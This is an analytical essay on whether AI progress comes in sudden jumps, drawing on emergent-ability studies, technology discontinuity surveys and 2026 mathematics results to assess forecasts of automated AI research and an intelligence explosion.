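In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues argued that such jumps might be a mirage created by the choice of metric. As *Agentic Large Language Models* explains, accuracy counts an answer as either right or wrong, whereas the probability a model gives to the right answer can rise smoothly. Wei and colleagues had already considered part of this explanation. On six of their tasks, the probability of the right answer improved in small models before accuracy did. But they noted that a lack of partial credit could not fully explain jumps on tasks where the model only had to choose a category.

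*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) argues that a smoother metric can also hide a real jump. The Brier score, for example, adds up the squared errors in a model's probabilities, so lower is better. With four equally common answers, a model that is always certain of option A averages 1.5, while a model that gives each option 25 per cent scores 0.75. The second score is half the first, even though neither model has learned anything about the questions. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that some tasks, including modular arithmetic and translation, still show jumps after the change of metric.

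Attempts to predict benchmark scores have had mixed results. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39 per cent). On the others, performance was noisy, showed no trend, got worse at some point or jumped abruptly.

*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) was more successful. It predicted accuracy on 12 popular benchmarks to within about two percentage points on average, for models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute as those used for the fit. However, it fitted the formula only to models that were already at least five points above chance, so its test doesn't show that anyone could have predicted when a model would first rise above chance.

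More recent work suggests that some jumps are real but partly random. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small networks of each size to add numbers, from hundreds of random starting points. At many sizes, the networks split into a group that had learned to handle longer numbers and a group that had not. The split remained with a continuous metric. As size increased, the share of successful networks mostly rose gradually, while the most common result jumped. A developer who trains only one model of each size would see a jump, and the size at which it appeared would depend partly on luck.

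Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found that the timing of jumps during training was similarly random. They studied ten training runs for each of several small language models. The ability to continue a repeated sequence appeared abruptly, at a different time in each run, but earlier on average in larger models. It appeared when the model learned which earlier words to attend to. Copying these attention patterns into a version of the model saved just before the jump recovered most of the improvement.

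*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) concludes that careful metrics reduce the irregularity without eliminating it. Most of these experiments used small models and simple tasks, so they don't show how often a frontier model will suddenly become able to solve a hard mathematical problem.

### How often technologies jump

Other technologies provide a rough base rate for sudden jumps in progress. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group expanded until 2020, examined 38 trends, such as the size of ships and the power of explosives. Twelve of them, or 32 per cent, contained at least one jump of more than a hundred years' progress that stood out clearly from the earlier trend. These jumps occurred at an average rate of about 0.1 per cent per trend per year and accounted for 14 per cent of all progress. Neither of the two AI trends in the survey, chess ratings and image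 recognition, had a jump of even ten years.

These figures are closer to an upper bound than to an average, because AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. *a prior for technological discontinuities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that about 4 technologies in 50, or 8 per cent, had jumps. That estimate is based on the author's guess that closer study would confirm a third of 12 apparent jumps.

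Some of the jumps occurred when steady progress crossed a threshold. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives the example of the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919. Aircraft had been getting faster for years, but they could not set a record for crossing the ocean until they could fly about 1,600 miles. By then they were about four times as fast as the best passenger ships.

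Jumps were also more common in individual features of a product, such as a ship's size, than in measures closer to its overall usefulness. Trends in product features averaged 4.6 jumps of at least ten years, compared with 0.7 for all other measures. The matrix multiplication exponent fits this pattern because it fell sharply without making computers any faster.

If the rate of 0.1 per cent a year applied to mathematics, hundred-year jumps would occur about four times a year across 4,000 separate records, so a few spectacular results in 2026 would be unsurprising. OpenAI's 372 results in October far exceed that number, but many of the solved problems had no trend of past records to compare against, so comparing the two numbers doesn't show whether jumps have become more common.

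### Where the threshold model falls short

The threshold model explains why competition averages look smooth while individual problems are solved suddenly. It can also explain why two companies refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis within about a day of each other, and why Anthropic's Fable could solve half of Astra's ten problems. But the model can fit almost any curve if one chooses the problems' difficulties after seeing the results, so a good fit is weak evidence for it.

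A list of problems whose difficulties vary widely would be a stricter test. If ability suddenly rose by ten points, the spread-out list in the example would gain about 20 solutions at once instead of two a month. On the bunched list, a sudden gain in ability could look much the same as steady growth past the threshold. But nobody knows how difficult an open problem is before someone solves it.

The model also assumes that each problem's difficulty stays fixed, but a new idea can make many problems easier for everyone. Other researchers quickly re-proved and extended OpenAI's matrix multiplication result, and others simplified the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, although neither group had suddenly become more able.

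The model also cannot predict the size of a step. It may help predict when an AI system will improve the matrix multiplication exponent, but not that the exponent will fall to 2.25 rather than 2.36. That depended on what the polynomial method could achieve. The model is also of little use for circle packings or the tours found by neural networks, where solutions improve gradually. As a record approaches the best possible value, the gains must eventually shrink even if the searcher keeps getting better.

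A new method can also improve for some time before it beats the record, so the record alone doesn't show that early progress. In Pass's version of the matrix multiplication algorithm, the exponent falls as one combines more polynomial products, but it doesn't beat the old record until one combines ten.

Grace describes the same pattern in the first intercontinental missiles. Rockets were improving faster than aircraft, so someone who followed both trends could have predicted the jump in the speed of transatlantic weapons. Mathematicians could similarly predict a jump from a promising new method, but only if its developers published results that fell short of the record.

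### Failed searches stay unpublished

Researchers have little reason to publish a search that found nothing. Suppose 20 teams each try 50 open problems, with a 2 per cent chance of solving each one. About 13 teams will solve at least one problem. If those teams publish only their successes, readers will see roughly 20 solved problems and none of the roughly 980 failures.

Unreported failures also make progress look more sudden than it was. In the threshold model, the chance of solving the single problem rises from 0.7 per cent in month 20 to 50 per cent in month 25. A developer who tried the problem every month would probably fail several times before succeeding. If the developer publishes only the success, outsiders can't see that the chance had been rising.

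The choice of cases introduces a similar bias. Matrix multiplication and 3-SAT attracted attention in 2026 because their records improved, while the best worst-case algorithm for the travelling salesman problem still takes roughly 2ⁿ steps. Sudden jumps in progress are therefore probably overrepresented among well-known cases, as they are in AI Impacts' survey.

There is also some bias in the other direction. Papers about language models' failures still circulate after newer models have overcome those failures, which can make a temporary weakness look like a permanent limit. The SAT tests of GPT-5 are one example.

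Complete reports, such as Georgiev and colleagues' account of AlphaEvolve, reduce the bias towards successes. Lists fixed in advance, such as FrontierMath Erdős, reduce it further because the organizers choose the problems before they know which ones a model can solve.

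## What this implies for forecasts of automated research

AI companies use their models for a growing share of AI research, and some forecasters expect the models to do all of it within a few years. Most of these forecasts extrapolate a trend in some measure of general ability. Since the summer of 2026, forecasters have also cited new results in mathematics, where a few famous successes and many unreported failures make the record hard to interpret.

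### Time horizons

The best-known trend is in the time horizons that the evaluation group METR publishes. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds on half of its attempts. If a model finishes most ten-minute tasks, half of the two-hour tasks and almost none that take a person a week, its horizon is two hours, however long the model itself takes.

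Horizons have grown roughly exponentially. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, gave these approximate doubling times:

| Period | Doubling time (days) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run average | 210 | 3.3-fold |
| 2024 | 185 | 3.9-fold |
| 2025, to August | 135 | 6.5-fold |

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, gives a doubling time of four months, or eightfold growth a year. In two years, a one-hour horizon would grow to 11 hours at the long-run rate, 42 hours at the 2025 rate and 64 hours at the four-month rate.

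The doubling time is fairly robust to errors in the human timings. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for failed human attempts and for tasks that nobody finished, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but this is only about five months of progress at four months per doubling.

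A more serious problem for extrapolation is that a steady doubling time does not mean steady progress in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, so some of the early growth in horizons required little improvement in ability.

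Estimates of AI performance are least certain for the longest tasks. In November 2026 METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) calculates a horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80 per cent success rate for the best models of 1 September 2026. That figure was converted from benchmark scores, not measured by observing models on tasks of that length.

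### Epoch's index and its test for acceleration

The benchmark scores come from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one number using the kind of logistic formula that Ho and colleagues fitted to 38 benchmarks. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra scores 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scores 167. Two newer models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, have since taken the lead on the overall index.

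Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested in April whether progress had sped up. The researchers took four measures and fitted eight curves to each, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a fixed date. They fitted each curve to the data up to some date, measured its error over the next six months, then added the next data point and repeated.

A single straight line did poorly at predicting the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. A pair of lines worked best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, with a jump between them. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the test shows that progress sped up but doesn't determine which curve it now follows.

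The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools. An acceleration would have been hard to detect, because WeirdML has only about a year of scores from before the reasoning models. Epoch AI also warns that the other three measures consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers have concentrated their training.

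In the threshold model, a steady rise in ability makes many problems solvable at about the same time. If reasoning models brought a jump in ability itself, the threshold model explains only part of the progress that followed.

### What the forecasts missed

No one could have used these measures to predict which open problems AI would solve in 2026. A time horizon requires a human completion time, which an unsolved problem doesn't have. The ECI is a better measure of general ability, but a gain in ECI points can't be converted into a number of theorems proved. The index rose by 20 points from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in mid-2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and by another 16 points to GPT-6 Astra, which was in public use by September 2026. Extending the earlier trend would have predicted the later index approximately. Over the same period, the number of new solutions found by AI systems grew from a handful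 to hundreds.

The few dated expectations that bear on mathematics were mostly too cautious. When Epoch AI launched its list of open problems in January 2026, it did expect AI to solve some of them soon. But around then it also published an interview with the mathematician Daniel Litt under a title suggesting that AI's mathematical abilities could stay "jagged" for a long time. One topic was whether AI could ever solve a Millennium Prize problem. According to a chapter heading in Patel's interview with Terence Tao, teams of people and AI will dominate mathematics "for a lot longer". Neither is a precise forecast, and Tao's could still turn out right, since people and AI both made crucial contributions to the Navier–Stokes solution.

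Forecasts of research automation were also too low. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, while METR's estimate for Anthropic in October was about two. Some errors went the other way. In 2025, Greenblatt saw reasonable arguments that time horizons might reach eight hours by that August, but they did not.

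The same forecast can look too slow by one measure and too fast by another. Mowshowitz looks at the pace of Anthropic's progress and places its speed-up several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid automation. Naam looks at the length of tasks the company's models can finish and argues that the same scenario greatly overestimates what AI can do on real research tasks.

### Mathematics as a preview

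The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has made the fullest case that the mathematical results predict research automation. Early in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

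Patel argues that AI does well in mathematics by combining great persistence with knowledge of many neighbouring fields, which lets it find connections that specialists missed. Toby Ord had objected that there is very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or opening up new fields. Patel accepts this, but concludes that a great deal is possible without those abilities, because AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without them.

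They also matter less in AI research, according to Patel. Mathematicians value a conjecture largely for the theory that comes out of it. An AI company wants to know whether a change makes training cheaper or the model better, and deep learning has needed little new theory over the past fifteen years. Patel's example is the transformer, whose central idea, attention, was already known before the 2017 paper. A friend of his at an AI company thinks someone could have put the pieces together two years earlier. A system that is good at combining known ideas might have done so.

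Patel also cites figures from the companies. At OpenAI, daily coding-agent spending by the top tenth of researchers rose from about $1,000 at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" more than 26 per cent of its research and development work, up from under 1 per cent in February. These figures measure how much the companies use AI, not how much faster they progress.

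METR tried to measure the progress itself by spending 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing roughly 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's models improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their earlier pace, with AI probably accounting for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a comment on the forum LessWrong, finds that the published data points also fit a one-off jump with Anthropic's Mythos models, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before.

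Outsiders can't settle how much AI has accelerated R&D at Anthropic, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The case for some acceleration is good, but the case for a factor of two rests partly on trusting METR's reading of data that outsiders can't see.

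AlphaEvolve is an older and more concrete example of AI speeding up AI development. In 2025 Google used it to make one kernel, a small and heavily used piece of code, 23 per cent faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. A kernel that is 23 per cent faster takes about 19 per cent less time, so this one must have accounted for roughly a twentieth of the training time. Even reducing its running time to zero would have saved only about 5 per cent. Small savings can add up across many kernels, but no kernel can save more than its own share of the training time.

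### Slow and expensive evaluators

AlphaEvolve could try thousands of kernels because timing one is quick and exact. Much of AI research has no test like that. A researcher who wants to know whether a new training method will make next year's model more useful can't find out in a few seconds, and sometimes has to wait until the model has been in use for months.

Pretraining loss, which scaling laws predict, is an exact measure of part of the work. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls it an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But pretraining loss doesn't depend on the later reinforcement learning stage, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems.

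Loss also takes a lot of compute and time to measure. An experiment that needs 10²⁴ operations would take about 12 days on a thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. A thousand such experiments run in sequence would take 32 years. By comparison, SATLUTION's agents got a full set of SAT results every hour. Companies can run many experiments in parallel, and most use far smaller models, but small experiments can give misleading results. The two best-known scaling laws for language models gave different answers about how to divide compute between model size and data.

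METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) tested AI assistance on a research task that does have a fast evaluator: making a fine-tuning script run faster. Participants had eight hours and were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This was a pilot study of a single task, and it compared the two models only with each other, so it doesn't show how much either helps compared with no AI.

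METR (2026) also evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and judged it substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR thought, with some uncertainty, that the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

### Is SAT a good analogy?

The history of SAT solvers is an imperfect guide for forecasting automated research. Hundreds of researchers have spent decades refining one method on a fixed task, while some of the largest advances in AI came from fairly simple designs that changed how researchers approached the problem. A young field with few settled methods may see more sudden advances than an old one. If so, extrapolating from the 5–15 per cent yearly gains that Grace found for SAT would make AI research look more predictable than it is.

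However, AI researchers spend most days tuning settings, fixing bugs, speeding up code and comparing variants on a benchmark, not inventing something like the transformer. This is close to what developers of SAT solvers do, so SATLUTION is a useful check on Patel's argument. Its agents had a well-scoped goal and a fast, exact evaluator, and they made perhaps two and a half years' worth of ordinary progress, with shrinking improvements towards the end. That is valuable, but far less than the surge in mathematics. The agents ran on models from 2025, so the experiment is worth repeating with the best models of late 2026.

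### Work that is harder to score

Evidence from work that is harder to check is mixed. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Deciding what to measure and which arguments to trust is a large part of a researcher's job.

Epoch AI tried to automate its own work, including graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the grading criteria on average. An Epoch researcher had tried something similar in February and seen AI fail every task, though he expected that to change by the end of the decade. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none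 of the six models tested later, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

The Remote Labor Index shows faster progress. It measures how often an AI agent's work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent managed 2.5 per cent. According to the table that Anthropic published with Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, that model reached 41.3 per cent, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra reached about 21 per cent. Clients commission freelance work whether or not a computer can check it, so these results weaken the claim that AI improves quickly only where answers are easy to verify, though Fable 5.2 still failed on more than half the projects.

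Naam's strongest evidence against rapid automation comes from OpenAI and Google, which have estimated how long a task their models can complete in their own staff's work. OpenAI's central estimate is about 12 minutes and Google's is about 9. Naam calculates a horizon of 26.7 hours from benchmarks, which is 133 times OpenAI's estimate and 177 times Google's. When Naam compares the same models on both measures, the ratios fall to 33 and 41, but these are still far too large for measurement error in the human timings to explain.

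Some of the gap may come from impossible requests. If 15 per cent of real requests are impossible, a model has to complete 94 per cent of the others to reach 80 per cent overall, and it will do that only on very short tasks. Naam considers this objection and the possibility that Anthropic is far ahead. Even so, a forecaster is almost certainly wrong to read a benchmark horizon of a day as the ability to do a day of a researcher's work.

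Patel (2026) accepts part of this criticism in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*. He agrees that models' weak ability to learn on the job limits their productivity, and says people are naive to think GPT-6 could already automate all office work.

### Returns to research effort

Whether automated research leads to an intelligence explosion depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Models of such an explosion represent this with a parameter, usually called r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If r is 2, doubling total effort quadruples efficiency, while if r is 0.5, total effort has to quadruple for efficiency to double.

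Now suppose AI does all the research, compute is fixed, and software that is twice as efficient provides twice as much research effort a month. Each doubling of efficiency requires 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before, but there is twice as much effort available. The time per doubling is therefore multiplied by

2^(1/r − 1)

If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next ones take:

| r | Second doubling (months) | Third | Fourth |
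|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24 | 48 | 96 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 |

If r is above 1, progress keeps accelerating until it meets some other limit, but if r is below 1, progress slows down even though the researchers keep getting better.

That calculation treats research as thinking alone. Experiments also need compute, and more efficient software may not reduce that need enough. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model in which labour and experimental compute matter equally, so effort is proportional to the square root of their product. If experimental compute stays fixed, quadrupling labour only doubles effort, and r has to exceed 2 before progress accelerates. In general, r times labour's share of the effort must exceed 1.

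Cotra applies the same model to METR's finding at Anthropic. A model's ability depends on its training compute and on algorithms that make the compute go further. Suppose each has contributed one unit of growth a year. Doubling the total from two units to four, with compute growing no faster than before, requires algorithms to contribute three. If labour and experimental compute matter equally to algorithmic progress, tripling that progress takes nine times the research labour. Cotra estimates that it would take four to nine times the labour, rising to perhaps ten once the easiest ideas have gone. This is close to the twelvefold figure that Anthropic's staff have given informally, but both are very uncertain.

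Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that the feedback would go very far. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he puts the chance of an explosion driven by software alone at 10–20 per cent over the next three years, because he thinks there is too little evidence for a higher figure. His median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, his opponent in the debate and a co-author of *AI 2027*, puts the chance of such an explosion above 50 per cent and expects AI research to be fully automated in 2027, by a narrow margin.

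### What algorithm histories can contribute

An estimate of r needs two growth rates, one for the performance of some software and one for the total effort behind it. SAT is attractive because researchers have measured solver performance so well, but competition results don't record how many hours people worked. With solvers improving by 10 per cent a year, r is about 2 if total effort grows by 5 per cent a year and about 0.5 if it grows by 20 per cent. The first value implies an explosion and the second a slowdown.

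The estimate of r depends even more on the choice of algorithm. Some mixed-integer solvers doubled in speed every year, which gives an r of 3.8 if effort grew by 20 per cent a year. The matrix multiplication exponent would have given an r close to zero for any period between 1987 and 2024, and an estimate made in 2025 would have missed what happened in 2026. Algorithm histories show how widely returns can vary between fields and over time, but they are a much weaker source for a single number to put into a model of AI research.

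More direct evidence comes from AI itself. Ho and colleagues estimated in December 2025 that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so each year a developer needs a sixth as much compute to reach the same ability. At that rate, efficiency doubles every 4.6 months. This implies an r above 1 if total research effort grew less than sixfold a year, and above 2 if it grew less than about 2.4-fold. This effort includes experimental compute, which grew quickly, so the second condition is far from certain.

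A year later, Kaplan also described algorithmic progress as the main source of recent growth in ability. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, also said this publicly. If algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold a year, 10²⁶ operations in late 2026 would achieve as much as 3.6 × 10²⁷ two years earlier. A forecaster who used only training compute would have badly underestimated these models.

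If algorithms contributed much more than compute, Cotra's calculation also changes. Doubling the overall rate of progress would require algorithmic progress to be only slightly more than twice as fast, and research labour to be about four times as large instead of nine. But Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. If that is right, labour's share of the effort is smaller and an explosion is less likely for any given r.

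### Rules for forecasting

A forecast should cover a long list of problems and give a range for the number solved, because single theorems are close to unpredictable. The range should allow for the possibility that one better model solves many problems at once. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 50 problems a 10 per cent chance of being solved within a year. If the outcomes were independent, the number solved would usually be between two and eight. The 10 per cent might instead combine an 80 per cent chance of a model that solves almost nothing with a 20 per cent chance of one that solves 40 per cent of the list. The average would still be five, but the likely results would be about one or about twenty.

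Whoever runs the test should choose the problems, the budget and the rules for counting a solution before any model sees the problems, and then publish every attempt with its cost. The problems should vary widely in difficulty. The easier ones could be recently solved but unpublished, as in First Proof, and the hardest could be well-known conjectures. Running last year's models on the same list also helps, because otherwise nobody can tell whether gains come from better models or larger budgets. A list made for research automation would need tasks that experts grade by hand, such as choosing which experiment to run next. Grading these tasks is slow, so the list will be short and its results noisy.

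Forecasts should include a separate probability for jumps. The matrix multiplication record had three large jumps in the 56 years to 2025, a rate of about 5 per cent a year. A forecaster following 20 independent records with the same rate should expect one jump a year on average, and at least one in 64 per cent of years. Fitting a trend line with a narrow margin of error to each record would miss nearly all of these jumps.

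Forecasts of research automation can take the same form, and Erdil's figures roughly do already. If there is about a 20 per cent chance of an explosion before 2029, and it would bring full automation, then a median of 2040 implies that the chance of full automation is about 10 per cent a year at first and about 4 per cent a year afterwards. The early rate is higher because it includes the chance that AI research soon starts accelerating itself, while the later rate reflects a slower trend if it doesn't.
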